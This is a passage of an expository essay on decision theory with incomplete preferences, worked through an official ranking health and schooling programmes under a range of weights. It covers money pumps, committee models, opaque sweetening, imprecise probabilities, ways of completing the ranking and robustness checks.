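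Petersen avoids this with a rule from the philosopher Richard Bradley. The rule removes every option that is worse than some other option, even if it also removes that other option, and then removes anything exactly as good as a removed option. When A, D and C are all available, this person removes D because A is better and C because D is better, and so chooses A at the start.

### Committees and contracts

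Another way to avoid the loss is to refuse any swap that isn't an improvement. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes someone who keeps whichever pizza they already have, pepperoni or mushroom. He models this person as a committee that makes a change only if no member objects, and argues that such a committee can represent any consistent ranking of finitely many options.

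The official's committee needs only two members, Maria, who puts a weight of 0.7 on health, and Tom, who puts 0.4 on it, because checking the two end weights is enough. Maria objects to swapping A+ for B, so the committee keeps A+. The committee's final choice depends on where it starts, which Wentworth considers realistic. For instance, a financial market can end up with different holdings depending on how past trades have distributed wealth among its traders.

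But a committee that refuses every swap that isn't an improvement can miss gains. Suppose it holds A, and the foundation offers B now and will later offer A+ to anyone who holds B. Maria vetoes B, so the committee keeps A and never gets A+, which she and Tom both prefer to A.

Wentworth later changed his mind about such committees. *Why Not Subagents?* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) argues that the committees have an incentive to fill the gaps in their rankings. The article responds to Thornley's proposal to build AI systems with deliberate gaps in their preferences. In its main example, two friends choosing a pizza together both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy above both and the other ranks it below both. Tom and Maria disagree about B in the same way. They can resolve this with a contract in which Maria stops vetoing swaps from A to B and, in return, Tom stops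 vetoing swaps from B to A+. The committee then has a complete ranking of the three, with A+ first, B second and A last.

Tom might lose from this contract if swaps from B to A+ came up much more often than swaps from A to B, so Wentworth and Lorell add randomness to it. Suppose the committee oversees 100 districts, of which 60 have A and 40 have B. Each district with A will be offered B, and then every district that has B by that point will be offered A+. Under the vetoes, no district switches. Under the contract without randomness, all 100 districts end up with A+, and Tom's average score falls from 6.08 to 5.8.

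The committee could instead accept every swap to B but accept each swap to A+ with only a 60% chance. On average, 40 districts would then have B, as before, and the other 60 would have A+ instead of A. Tom's average would rise to 6.2, and Maria's would rise from 6.44 to 6.56.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that the same trick works whenever one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both. Once a committee has used up all such gains, it behaves as if it had a single utility function. Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in their argument. The members might expect different offers, in which case no contract may suit both. The members also look ahead when signing the contract but not when trading.

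That inconsistency is the weak point. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that the argument considers only one way of choosing with an incomplete ranking, in which each member vetoes any immediate loss without considering later choices. The committee gained by accepting B on the way to A+, and an official who looks ahead can do the same without a contract. The official knows that A+ will be on offer, so they rule out staying with A and may either stop at B or go on to A+. Neither course requires the official to rank B against A or A+.

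### Two choices that add up to a loss

Separate choices can combine badly even without any swaps. Suppose the official first picks A, which scores (8, 4), over B, which scores (5, 8). The official then chooses between another programme that scores (8, 4) and one that scores (4, 7). This pair is also unranked, because (4, 7) is ahead by 0.2 when the weight on health is 0.4 and behind by 1.9 when it is 0.7. The official picks (4, 7). The two chosen programmes together score (12, 11), but the opposite choices would have scored (13, 12).

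In the first choice the official gave up four points of schooling for three of health, and in the second the official gave up four points of health for three of schooling. The first trade is worthwhile only if the weight on health is at least 4/7, and the second only if it is at most 3/7.

Remembering the programmes that the official has turned down isn't always enough to prevent this. It works here because (4, 7) is worse than B. But if the choices came in the opposite order, the official could take (4, 7) over (8, 4) and then A over B, since A isn't worse than anything the official turned down. The total would still be (12, 11). Thornley states his rule for final outcomes, so it applies to the totals when scores add up.

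The official can avoid the loss by ranking whole plans:

| First choice | Second choice | Total | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.7 | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 4) | (16, 8) | 11.2 | 13.6 | above 4/7 |
| A | (4, 7) | (12, 11) | 11.4 | 11.7 | never |
| B | (8, 4) | (13, 12) | 12.4 | 12.7 | between 3/7 and 4/7 |
| B | (4, 7) | (9, 15) | 12.6 | 10.8 | below 3/7 |

The plan with a total of (12, 11) is worse than the plan with (13, 12). The remaining three plans, including (13, 12), are unranked against each other, so the official may follow any of them.

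Whether (12, 11) is a loss depends on who gets the programmes. Adding the scores is reasonable if both choices affect the same people. But suppose the first choice is for a district where everyone shares Maria's priorities and the second is for one where everyone shares Tom's. Maria's district prefers A to B, by 6.8 to 5.9, and Tom's prefers (4, 7) to (8, 4), by 5.8 to 5.6, so each gets the programme it prefers. An official who changed both choices to raise the total would make both districts worse off by their own priorities.

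### Does planning complete the ranking?

Petersen turns the ranking of plans into a general rule. At each step, the official considers the plans that are still open and acceptable, and avoids any that was worse than another such plan earlier on. Petersen proves that someone who follows this rule never ends up with a result worse than another they could have had, and never has to choose against their own ranking. The proof covers both people who reconsider their plans at every step and people who reason backwards from the end, and it extends to many cases with chance events along the way.

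In a discussion below the article, Wentworth objects that the rule only moves the completion of the ranking to the start, because the planner picks a plan and from then on behaves as if they had a complete ranking that fits it. Petersen answers that picking a plan doesn't reveal a preference for it. Someone who picks B from A, A+ and B might pick A+ if they faced the same choice again, so they don't rank B above A+.

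The official's example partly supports each of them. Before the first choice, three plans were open and the ranking favoured none of them, as Petersen holds. But a longer series leaves less freedom. Suppose that after taking A over B, the official faces some smaller choices, each offering 0.75 more points of schooling for one point less of health. Taking the extra schooling once leaves the total unranked against the total of the opposite choices, but taking it twice makes the total worse at every admissible weight. As such choices accumulate, plans whose parts imply very different weights are ruled out, and the official comes to behave like someone with one fixed weight, though the official can still decide which weight that is.

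Petersen proves limits on how much this can narrow the official's choices when unexpected options appear. Some of these results assume that the options divide into groups, with every pair ranked inside a group and no pair ranked across groups. The official's programmes don't divide this way, since A and B are both ranked against C but not against each other. A more general result does apply, and it shows that the official can still choose between options that are all unranked against one another, as long as none of them is worse than any other option.

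### Memory, foresight and commitment

If earlier choices don't affect later offers, remembering past options is enough to avoid ending up worse off. An official who took A without knowing that a second choice was coming can remember that B was available, see that (4, 7) would now bring the total to (12, 11), and take (8, 4) instead. The official can conveniently record past choices as the range of weights consistent with all of them. Taking A over B narrows this range to between 4/7 and 0.7. If the official always chooses the programme that scores highest at one fixed weight inside that range, the total will never be worse than another they could have had.

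However, somebody has to keep this record. If the health department makes the first choice and the education department makes the second, each may be unaware of what the other gave up.

Foresight matters when one choice determines which offers come next. If an official holds A and refuses B, not knowing that A+ would follow, remembering past choices can't recover A+. A complete ranking wouldn't help either, since an official who was sure that A is better than B would also refuse B. Surprises can also rule out an option that would otherwise be acceptable. If the official takes B over A+ and the foundation then unexpectedly offers A, the official has to keep B, even though B and A are unranked.

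This commitment is milder than resolute choice, in which people may stick to a plan even when they would now prefer to abandon it. Gustafsson thinks that choosing against one's preference is irrational, but an official who follows Petersen's rule never has to do so. The official only has to rule out some options that the ranking alone would allow.

That may still be a lot to ask of a successor. Suppose that after one official chooses A, voters elect another to put schooling first. The new official may see no reason to let a predecessor's choice rule out (4, 7), which the public range of weights permits. But taking it would leave the district one point lower on both health and schooling than it could have been.

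## Choosing between risky options

The official's rule for lotteries compares their expected scores at every admissible weight. It can rank one lottery above another even when the first is certain not to produce a better programme than the second would have. Philosophers disagree about whether the official should follow the rule in such cases.

### Two sealed boxes

Caspar Hare introduced the puzzle in *Take the sugar* (2010). In the official's version, a foundation tosses a fair coin and puts one programme in each of two boxes. On heads, box 1 holds A and box 2 holds B, and on tails they are swapped. The foundation then adds 0.2 to both scores of the programme in box 1. The official has to choose a box without opening either one or seeing how the coin landed.

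| Box | Heads | Tails | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | A+ (8.2, 4.2) | B+ (5.2, 8.2) | (6.7, 6.2) |
| Box 2 | B (5, 8) | A (8, 4) | (6.5, 6) |

Box 1's expected score is 0.2 higher than box 2's at every weight, so the rule ranks box 1 higher. But A+ is unranked against B, and B+ is unranked against A, so the programme in box 1 is not better than the one in box 2, however the coin landed. Philosophers call this case opaque sweetening because the improvement is too small to settle the choice between A and B, and the boxes hide which programme each contains.

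*Hard Choices Made Harder* (Doody 2021) traces the puzzle to four principles that can't all hold if rankings may have gaps. A state is one way the uncertainty could turn out, such as a coin landing heads.

- Neutrality: lotteries that give the same outcomes with the same chances are equally good.
- Strict dominance: a lottery that gives a better outcome in every state is better.
- Sensitivity to sweetening: if x is better than y, and y is exactly as good as z, then x is better than z.
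- Never worse: if x doesn't give a better outcome than y in any state, nobody has to prefer x to y.

Suppose a third box holds A on heads and B on tails, with nothing added. It gives the same programmes as box 2 with the same chances, so by neutrality the two are equally good. Box 1 is better than the third box in both states, so by sensitivity to sweetening it is better than box 2. This contradicts the never-worse principle.

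People who rank lotteries by expected scores give up the never-worse principle. Doody classes Sen's intersection approach, Levi's theory and the economists' multi-utility representations with this view. Those who instead compare lotteries state by state give up neutrality, denying that box 2 and the third box are equally good, because in each state one holds A and the other holds B.

### The case for comparing state by state

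Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend a close relative of the never-worse principle. They hold that an option is permissible if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Ordinary dominance reasoning also compares outcomes within each state, and they see their principle as its natural extension to rankings with gaps.

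Hare had argued for box 1 by comparing the choice with a simpler game. A single box holds A or B, depending on a coin toss, and the official can take it with or without the extra 0.2. Anyone would take the extra. The two-box game offers the same chances, so Hare concludes that the official should take box 1. Bales and colleagues reply that the extra is an obvious choice in the single-box game only because it improves the outcome in every state, which it doesn't do in the two-box game.

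Bales and colleagues test this by replacing the coin with a die, so that box 1 holds A only if the die lands on six. Taking the extra is still obviously right in the single-box game, but the official's rule no longer ranks the boxes in the two-box game. They conclude that rules like Hare's require choosing the sweetened box only when the chances are exactly equal, which seems to fit poorly with the intuition behind those rules.

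That overstates the problem for the official. Because the weights are limited to a range, box 1 remains better as long as its chance of holding A is between about 39% and 58%. Outside those limits, the boxes give clearly different chances of A, so the official's doubts about how health compares with schooling rightly affect the choice.

Another argument is that an official who could see inside the boxes would have no preference between their contents, and it seems permissible for the official to adopt now the attitude they would certainly have with that information. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield similarly argues that we care about achieving value, and that a requirement to take box 1 goes beyond this and amounts to an "expected-value fetish".

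### The case for expected scores

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that we can't adopt every attitude our informed selves are certain to have. Suppose the official will fund A and can choose whether the extra 0.2 is added on heads or on tails. After the toss, the official will certainly prefer one arrangement to the other, but before it they should be indifferent. Similarly, someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that one of the bets will turn out better than not betting, but may still be wise to decline both. Defenders of the full-information argument have to explain why we should adopt an informed self's lack of preference but not these other attitudes.

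The charge of fetishism also fails. In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), the philosopher Ralf Bader gives an argument for choosing box 1 that doesn't use expected values. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome a higher chance. Box 1 gives a 50% chance of something at least as good as A+, and box 2 gives none. The boxes give equal chances of something at least as good as A, and equal chances of something at least as good as B.

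The official can also look at each valued thing separately. Box 1 has 0.2 more expected health and 0.2 more expected schooling, so both considerations favour it. Bales and colleagues object to this way of counting reasons. In their example, a charity offers someone who has lost everything in a fire one of two boxes. Each contains a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual clothes shop, depending on a coin toss. On heads, both boxes also contain a free suit. The right-hand box always has an extra dollar, but on heads only the left-hand box combines the suit with the casual voucher, which this person wants far more than anything else on offer. Both boxes have the same chances of each voucher and of the suit, so considering each item separately favours the right-hand box for its extra dollar, although the left-hand box is clearly better.

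The example shows that a person can't always value parts separately, since the suit is worth more to someone who also has casual clothes. This doesn't affect the official's scores, because a point of health adds the same amount whatever the schooling score is. It also doesn't affect the expected-score rule, which takes expectations over whole outcomes and would favour the left-hand box.

Comparing state by state also creates problems of its own. Bales and colleagues find a stronger principle attractive, under which an option is obligatory if it is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better. Francis and Gustafsson show that a preference rule of this kind leads in a circle. Suppose that there are three equally likely states:

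| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

The rule favours lottery G1 over G2 because G1 is better in the first state and the two are unranked in the others. By the same reasoning, it favours G2 over G3 and G3 over G1, even though all three lotteries give the same programmes with the same probabilities.

The weaker never-worse principle avoids this circle but still has odd results. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) shows that it conflicts with valuing a gamble over a single good by its average. Suppose that one programme has a schooling score of 6 and a health score of 4 on heads or 8 on tails. Another has a health score of 6 and a schooling score of 4 on heads or 9 on tails. Both average 6 in health, but the second averages 6.5 in schooling and the first only 6, so the second is better. But neither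 programme's outcome ranks above the other's on heads or on tails, so the never-worse principle permits choosing the first.

Hare worked out a full state-by-state theory, which he called deferentialism, before leaning towards a rule like Levi's. Deferentialism lets a person use a different admissible weight in each state. The official could then refuse an even chance of gaining 1.5 points of health or losing one, with schooling unchanged, by weighting health at 0.4 if it improves and 0.7 if it declines, even though no single weight could justify refusing.

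Francis and Gustafsson also give a direct argument for box 1. They assume transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which lets us ignore any state where two lotteries have the same outcome when we compare them. They also assume that if one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect, it doesn't matter which of the two comes up on heads and which on tails. This applies to A paired with C and to B paired with C, because A and B both dominate C.

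| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | A | B | C |
| H2 | C | B | A |
| H3 | B | C | A |
| H4 | B | A | C |

Each lottery differs from the one above it only by a swap between C and another programme, so each is exactly as good as the one above it, and H1 is as good as H4. Both H1 and H4 give C in state 3. If we ignore that state, getting A in state 1 and B in state 2 is as good as getting B in state 1 and A in state 2. It follows that box 2 is as good as box 3, and that box 1 is better than both.

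The argument is strong because its assumption about swaps covers only pairs that the official can rank by dominance. Anyone who rejected that assumption would have to give up almost all reasoning based on probabilities.

A case from Doody remains awkward for the expected-score side. In the official's terms, the choice is between box 1 with a smaller improvement of 0.175 and the roll of a die. If the die lands on one, the official gets box 2. If it lands on any other number, the official gets box 1 with the full 0.2. The expected improvement from the die is about 0.167, so the official's rule requires choosing the certain 0.175. But the die gives a better programme in five cases out of six and never gives a worse one.

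Doody thinks anyone who requires the certain option must explain why. The most likely explanation is that counting states ignores how large the differences are. The die gains only 0.025 five times out of six. On a one, it loses 0.175 on average over the coin's two results, although the official cannot rank either result alone as a loss.

### Better lotteries without better outcomes

The official's rule also ranks a fair coin toss between A and B above E, although neither A nor B is better than E. Swapping heads and tails makes no difference here, so someone could take box 1 and still find this ranking strange. The ranking violates a principle Lederman calls negative dominance, under which one lottery is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second.

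Lederman shows how hard it is to keep this principle. Mira collects matchsticks and marbles. Each additional matchstick is worth as much to her as the last, the same is true of marbles, and she is neutral about risk. She can't rank gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles, written (4, −2), against keeping what she has, and she can't rank (−2, 4) against it either.

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks is exactly as good to her as what she has now, and the same is true of marbles.
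2. By independence, an equal chance of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) is also exactly as good.
3. Improving (−4, 0) to (−4, 4), and (0, −4) to (4, −4), makes this lottery better than what she has.
4. In the improved lottery, (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in matchsticks, so an even chance of them is worth (−2, 4). Similarly, an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is worth (4, −2).
5. An even chance of (−2, 4) and (4, −2) is therefore better than what she has, although neither outcome is.

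Mira has to give up either negative dominance or independence, unless she stops valuing gambles over one good by their average. Lederman doesn't choose between them. Giving up negative dominance means preferring a lottery because of some feature of the lottery as a whole, and that preference needs an explanation. In a more formal paper, Lederman proves that a theory can consistently keep negative dominance and drop independence, but it remains unclear why independence should fail in a case like Mira's.

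Francis and Gustafsson have a good example against negative dominance. A job candidate can take $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, or toss a coin between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so it is worse on average on both counts. Someone could sensibly prefer the fixed offer to the coin toss without being able to rank it against either of the packages the toss could give. The official's coin toss is the reverse case, because there the lottery is better on average.

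Negative dominance is especially hard to accept in public policy. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) show in *Share the Sugar* that even a weak version of it conflicts with a weak form of the Pareto principle for prospects, under which a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. Similarly, an official who accepted negative dominance could not rank the coin toss above E even if everyone in the district preferred the toss, as Maria and Tom do.

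### How gaps spread

Two options that could otherwise be ranked can become unranked if there is a small chance that they lead to unranked outcomes. Suppose that option Y gives A with chance p and otherwise E. Option Z gives B with chance p and otherwise a programme that scores (5.95, 5.95). Y's lead over Z is p(7w − 4) + 0.05(1 − p). The first term comes from the difference between A and B, and the second from E's small advantage over the programme. At a weight of 0.4 the lead is 0.05 − 1.25p, which reaches zero when p is 4%. Y is better than Z at every admissible weight when p is below 4%, and the two are unranked when p is above 4%.

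The threshold depends on how large the ordinary advantage is compared with the unranked difference. If A and B were a hundred times further apart at every weight, a chance of about 1 in 2,400 would be enough to leave Y and Z unranked. If Y and Z both gave E in the ordinary case, they would be unranked at any chance above zero, by independence.

If A and B come up in the same state, the stronger state-by-state principle would rank Y above Z whenever p is below 100%. Even if p were 99%, a 0.05 advantage in the remaining 1% of cases would be enough. The official's rule is more cautious because it weighs that advantage against how much worse A might be than B.

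Many policies resemble Y and Z. A clinic has fairly predictable effects in its first few years, but it may also affect whether people move to the district, what work they do and what later governments build there. In fifty years the district might be healthier but less educated as a result, or the reverse.

These distant effects don't affect the ranking if they are equally likely to go either way under both policies, as in the example of the two boxes. Suppose a clinic adds 0.2 to both scores now, and the district has an even chance of ending up like A or like B whether or not the clinic is built. The distant effects cancel out in the expected scores, so the clinic is better. An official following the never-worse principle couldn't conclude this, because building the clinic might change which of the two futures comes about. Since almost any policy might do that, the principle would permit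 nearly every choice. This is a strong practical reason for using expected scores.

The effects don't cancel if the clinic makes one future more likely. The clinic is still better as long as it raises the chance of A by no more than 1/6, or the chance of B by no more than 2/9. If the futures were a hundred times further apart, the two policies would be unranked if the clinic raised the chance of A by more than 1/600, and few officials could rule out a shift that small.

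If many policies are unranked for this reason, most of them are maximal, so the ranking rules out very few. It is still useful for comparing options with the same distant effects, such as two ways of running one clinic.

### Imprecise probabilities

So far the official has known the chances, but nobody knows the exact probability that a clinic will change a district fifty years later. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule for such cases in a 1986 paper, published in a journal in 2002. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) describes the rule for a person who has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. One option is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. This is the intersection approach with probabilities in place of weights. Bewley's model has a single utility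 function, so the person can rank any two certain outcomes, and gaps in the ranking arise only from uncertainty about the facts.

For example, suppose the official is sure that the weight on health is 0.5, so D is worth 5. A new programme would turn out either like A, worth 6, or like C, worth 3.5, and experts put the chance that it turns out like A between 50% and 80%. Its expected score is between 4.75 and 5.5, so the official can't rank it against D.

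Imprecise probabilities also weaken the case for box 1. The official could rank it above box 2 because a fair coin gives each result a chance of exactly one half. If the official knew only that the chance of A being in box 1 was between 30% and 70%, the boxes would be unranked, because that range goes beyond the limits of 39% and 58%. Distant effects therefore cancel only if the official has reason to think their probabilities are nearly balanced, and having no idea which way they will go is not such a reason.

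An official with both imprecise weights and imprecise probabilities can require agreement across every combination of the two. Suppose the chance p in options Y and Z is somewhere between 1% and 10%. As with weights alone, only the ends of each range matter, so the official has to check four combinations.

| Weight on health | Y's lead if p is 1% | Y's lead if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0375 | −0.075 |
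| 0.7 | 0.0585 | 0.135 |

Y and Z are unranked only because both the probability p and the weight are imprecise. If the official were sure that p was 3%, Y would be better at every admissible weight, and if they were sure that the weight was 0.55, Y would be better at every probability from 1% to 10%.

This result depends on combining the lowest weight with the highest probability, and perhaps nobody holds both. Suppose the ranges come from two advisers. Tom puts a weight of 0.4 on health and thinks p is 3%, while Maria puts 0.7 on health and thinks p is 10%. Both rank Y above Z. The gap appears only when the official combines Tom's weight with Maria's probability. If each adviser's weight and probability are reasonable independently of each other, the combination is reasonable too and the gap is real. But if the official is only trying to respect the advisers' overall judgements, there is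 no gap.

Nakamura and Yanagita study other ways to combine the opinions of advisers who each have a range of probabilities. In the broadest class of rules they consider, one option is at least as good as another if at least one adviser finds it so at every probability in their range. This settles more comparisons than Bewley's rule but can violate transitivity. Suppose the weight is 0.4, one adviser thinks p is between 1% and 3%, and another thinks it is between 5% and 10%. The first ranks Y above Z and the second ranks Z above Y, so the official would have to call the two options equally good, although neither adviser thinks so, whereas Bewley's rule would leave them unranked.

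Evidence or argument can help close a gap in the ranking of Y and Z. If a study showed that p is at most 4%, Y would be better at every admissible weight. If a study is impossible, a good argument that the weight on health is at least 0.51 would make Y better at every probability up to 10%.

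## Completing the ranking and testing the result

Evidence and argument may never narrow the ranges enough to settle every comparison, but a finance ministry may still ask the official to rank every programme. The official then needs a completion, a complete ranking that replaces the partial one. A completion is faithful if it keeps every comparison the official had already settled. Several faithful completions are available, and they don't all put the same programme first.

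### Many ways to complete a ranking

Edward Szpilrajn proved in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel* (1930) that every partial ordering has a faithful completion. For a finite list, the official can pick any unranked pair, rank it either way, add whatever follows by transitivity, and repeat until no gaps remain. If the official ranks E above A, which already ranks above D, then E must also rank above D, which fills a second gap. The new comparison can't contradict the old ones, because that would require A to already rank at least as high as E, and the two were unranked. For infinitely many options, the proof uses the axiom of choice, which guarantees that a completion exists without constructing one.

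A ranking doesn't have to be transitive to be completed faithfully. Zeller and Stevens (2025), in *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem*, used proof-checking software to verify a general version of the theorem. They also verified that a ranking has a faithful completion exactly when it is Suzumura consistent, so someone can complete their judgements before drawing every conclusion that follows from them.

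The theorem gives no reason to prefer one completion to another. A lemma in Dushnik and Miller's *Partially Ordered Sets* (1941) shows that, for any unranked pair, some completion ranks the first option higher and another ranks the second higher. The official's settled comparisons put C last and A above D, which leaves 12 possible orders, or 31 if programmes may tie. Only six of the 12 can be produced by some single weight on health between 0.4 and 0.7. Three of the other six put E first, which no weight in that range does.

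### Settling on one weight

The simplest method is to fix a weight. Equal weights put B first and tie A with E, but they are not neutral because they depend on the scales. If the official marked schooling out of twenty, equal weights would give health a weight of 1/3 on the original scales, which is outside the admissible range.

A weight of 0.55, the middle of the official's range, gives B 6.35, A 6.2 and E 6. A weight of 0.6 is just as admissible and puts A first, with 6.4 to B's 6.2.

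The official could instead treat the range as uncertainty, assign a probability to each weight and average the scores. Because each score is linear in the weight, this gives the same result as using the average weight. If all weights from 0.4 to 0.7 are equally likely, the average is 0.55 and B scores highest.

Treating all weights as equally likely settles the choice, even though it sounds like an admission of ignorance. A weight on health between 0.4 and 0.7 is equivalent to a health-to-schooling ratio between 2/3 and 7/3. If the official treats all these ratios as equally likely instead, the average weight on health is about 0.584, and A comes first with 6.34 to B's 6.25. An official who knows only the two limits has no reason to spread the probability evenly over weights rather than over ratios.

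A method that avoids averaging has the same problem. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (2024) compares students using 100,000 randomly drawn sets of weights and reports how often each student beats each of the others. For the official's programmes, B beats A at 57% of the admissible shares, but A beats B at 60% of the admissible ratios. The percentages at least show that the comparison is close, which a single averaged score would hide.

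*Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (2026) shows that a planner's average weights determine the ranking of riskless outcomes but can leave the ranking of risky reforms open. The official avoids this problem by using expected scores, so the average weights are enough to rank risky programmes too. The problem would matter if the advisers behind the weights disliked variation in their own scores.

For example, a coin toss between A and B gives a score of 5.6 or 6.8 at Tom's weight of 0.4, and 6.8 or 5.9 at Maria's weight of 0.7. At a weight of 0.55 it gives 6.2 or 6.35, so it carries little risk. Suppose everyone has the same risk-averse utility, −e^(−s) for a score of s. Tom would then value the coin toss the same as a certain score of 6.03, and Maria the same as a certain 6.25, for an average of 6.14. An adviser with a weight of 0.55 would value it at 6.27. A programme certain to score 6.2 at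 every weight would therefore beat the coin toss if the official averaged Tom's and Maria's valuations, but lose to it if the official averaged their weights first.

### Using the whole range

Other rules keep the whole range and summarize how each programme does across it. Maximin ranks programmes by their lowest score at any admissible weight. A's lowest score is 5.6, B's is 5.9 and E's is 6, so E comes first. A programme's regret at a given weight is how far it scores below the best programme at that weight. Minimax regret ranks programmes by their largest regret, and E again comes first, with 0.8 against 0.9 for B and 1.2 for A.

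The opposite of maximin is to evaluate each programme at the weight that gives it the highest score. Researchers who compare countries call this the benefit-of-the-doubt approach. A and B tie at 6.8 under it, and E comes fourth. The Hurwicz rule mixes a programme's best and worst scores.

The geometric mean combines the two scores differently. With equal weights, it is the square root of health times schooling, so it favours balanced programmes. B ranks first with 6.32.

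| Method | A | B | C | D | E | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 6 | B |
| Weight of 0.55 on health | 6.2 | 6.35 | 3.55 | 5.4 | 6 | B |
| Weight of 0.6 on health | 6.4 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 6 | A |
| Lowest score (maximin) | 5.6 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 6 | E |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 | E |
| Highest score | 6.8 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 6 | A and B |
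| Geometric mean | 5.66 | 6.32 | 3.46 | 3 | 6 | B |

Maximin and minimax regret both choose E, which Levi's rule excludes because it is not best at any admissible weight. They appeal to an official who fears being badly wrong. But a fair coin toss between A and B has a lowest expected score of 6.2 and a largest regret of 0.6, so both rules rank it above E, even though they rank E above both A and B. This violates independence, which requires a gamble between two options worse than E to be worse than E too. An expected-utility maximizer therefore can't use either rule to rank lotteries.

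Maximin also judges different programmes by different weights. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) point out in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* that this makes the comparison hard to interpret. When the official compares A's 5.6 with B's 5.9, A's score uses Tom's weight and B's uses Maria's, although nobody holds both views.

Minimax regret has a different flaw, because its result depends on which other programmes are on the list. If A is no longer available, B's largest regret falls to 0.7, because the best rival at a weight of 0.7 is now D with 6.6. E's largest regret stays at 0.8, so the choice changes from E to B, even though the official wasn't going to fund A. *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023) finds that adding options can cause similar reversals in another rule built from many weights, even when the new options are unranked against all the existing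 ones.

### Checking that a completion is faithful

The geometric mean isn't faithful because it ranks C above D, by 3.46 to 3, although D is better than C at every admissible weight. The other methods in the table keep all five settled comparisons.

A faithful completion must keep strict comparisons strict, as Zeller and Stevens's definition requires. If it only had to keep every true statement of the form "x is at least as good as y", the official could satisfy the definition by calling all five programmes equally good. Zeller and Stevens also define a stricter standard, under which a completion cannot tie options that were previously unranked. Equal weights fail this standard because they tie A with E.

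If the official will use the completion for other options, checking the five programmes isn't enough. Maximin ties A with X, the outcome worth 5.6 at every weight, although the official ranks A higher. Foster and colleagues give a starker case with three valued things and no limits on the weights. Maximin ties (2, 3, 3) with (2, 4, 4), which dominates it, because both are worth 2 when the first thing has all the weight.

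A single weight at the end of the range can fail in the same way, since A and X also tie at 0.4. For lotteries over the programmes, the only faithful completions that satisfy the expected-utility axioms use a weight strictly between 0.4 and 0.7.

When a completion fails this test, the original partial ranking may be what needs correcting. An official who finds it plausible that C is better than D, because D provides almost no schooling, should doubt the weighted sums behind that ranking. The remedy is to change the scores and rebuild the partial ranking. Foster and colleagues show how to do this for a geometric mean, which becomes a weighted sum when logarithms replace the scores. With the same range of weights, C and D would then be unranked. But the official would need to ask people about the range again, because the weights would now apply to percentage gains instead of points.

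### Moving the weight

The official should also check whether the programme that comes first would still come first at the other admissible weights. B wins at 0.55 and A wins at 0.6, so neither does. For this check, people must agree on the range of weights in advance. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, likewise assume agreement on the minimum and maximum weight for each component of an index.

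Foster and colleagues measure how robust a comparison is by dividing one option's lead at the chosen weight by the sum of that lead and the other option's largest lead anywhere in the range. At a weight of 0.55, B leads A by 0.15, and A's largest lead over B is 0.9, at a weight of 0.7. The robustness is 0.15/1.05, or about 14%. B therefore stays ahead if the official allows weights up to 14% of the way from 0.55 to each limit of the range, which makes the highest allowed weight 4/7. B's lead over E is much more robust, at 78%.

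A high robustness figure doesn't make a weight more reasonable. B's lead over A has a robustness of 36% with equal weights and 57% with a weight of 0.4, only because those weights are further from 4/7. An official who wanted a robust result could get one by choosing an extreme weight.

Analysts who test published indices should check both the ranking and the scores, since one can be stable when the other isn't. *Estimating multidimensional poverty under incomplete data in North Macedonia* (2026) tests three alternative sets of weights for its two domains, geographic access and socio-economic conditions. The national poverty rate varies from 2.59% to 9.49%, but the ranking of municipalities hardly changes, and its rank correlation with the original is at least 0.93. A government could use the ranking to decide where to send help, but shouldn't rely on the rate. By contrast, *Mitigating subjectivity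 and bias in AI development indices* (2024) finds an unstable ranking. It draws weights at random for an index that ranks countries on AI, and finds that most countries are unlikely to keep their published places.

Maximin and minimax regret use no single weight, so the official has to test them by changing the limits of the range instead. If the upper limit is 0.68 instead of 0.7, minimax regret chooses B, and if it is 0.65, maximin does too. The official can't defend 0.7 that precisely, so neither rule gives a dependable reason for choosing E.

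### Ties and near-ties

Equal weights tie A with E but put A+ ahead of E, 6.2 to 6. At a weight of 0.4, E still leads A+ by 0.2. By the small-improvement test, the official therefore doesn't judge A and E equally good, and the tie comes only from choosing equal weights.

The benefit-of-the-doubt approach does worse because it ties the two leading programmes, A and B. Any improvement to either, however small, would then decide which one gets the money.

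Near-ties cause the same trouble. At a weight of 0.55, A+ scores 6.4, B scores 6.35 and A scores 6.2. Adding 0.2 to A's scores would change the choice, and two competent assessors could easily differ by that much. Programme managers who know the weight can also work out exactly how much they would need to exaggerate to change the choice.

This doesn't make the weight wrong, since any complete ranking must depend on small differences somewhere. The test shows where it does, and there the official should check the scores again or decide on another basis, such as cost.

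### What a completed list leaves out

At a weight of 0.55, the completed order is B, A, E, D, C. Five of its ten comparisons, such as A over D, hold at every admissible weight. The other five depend on the official's choice of 0.55, and the list alone doesn't show which are which.

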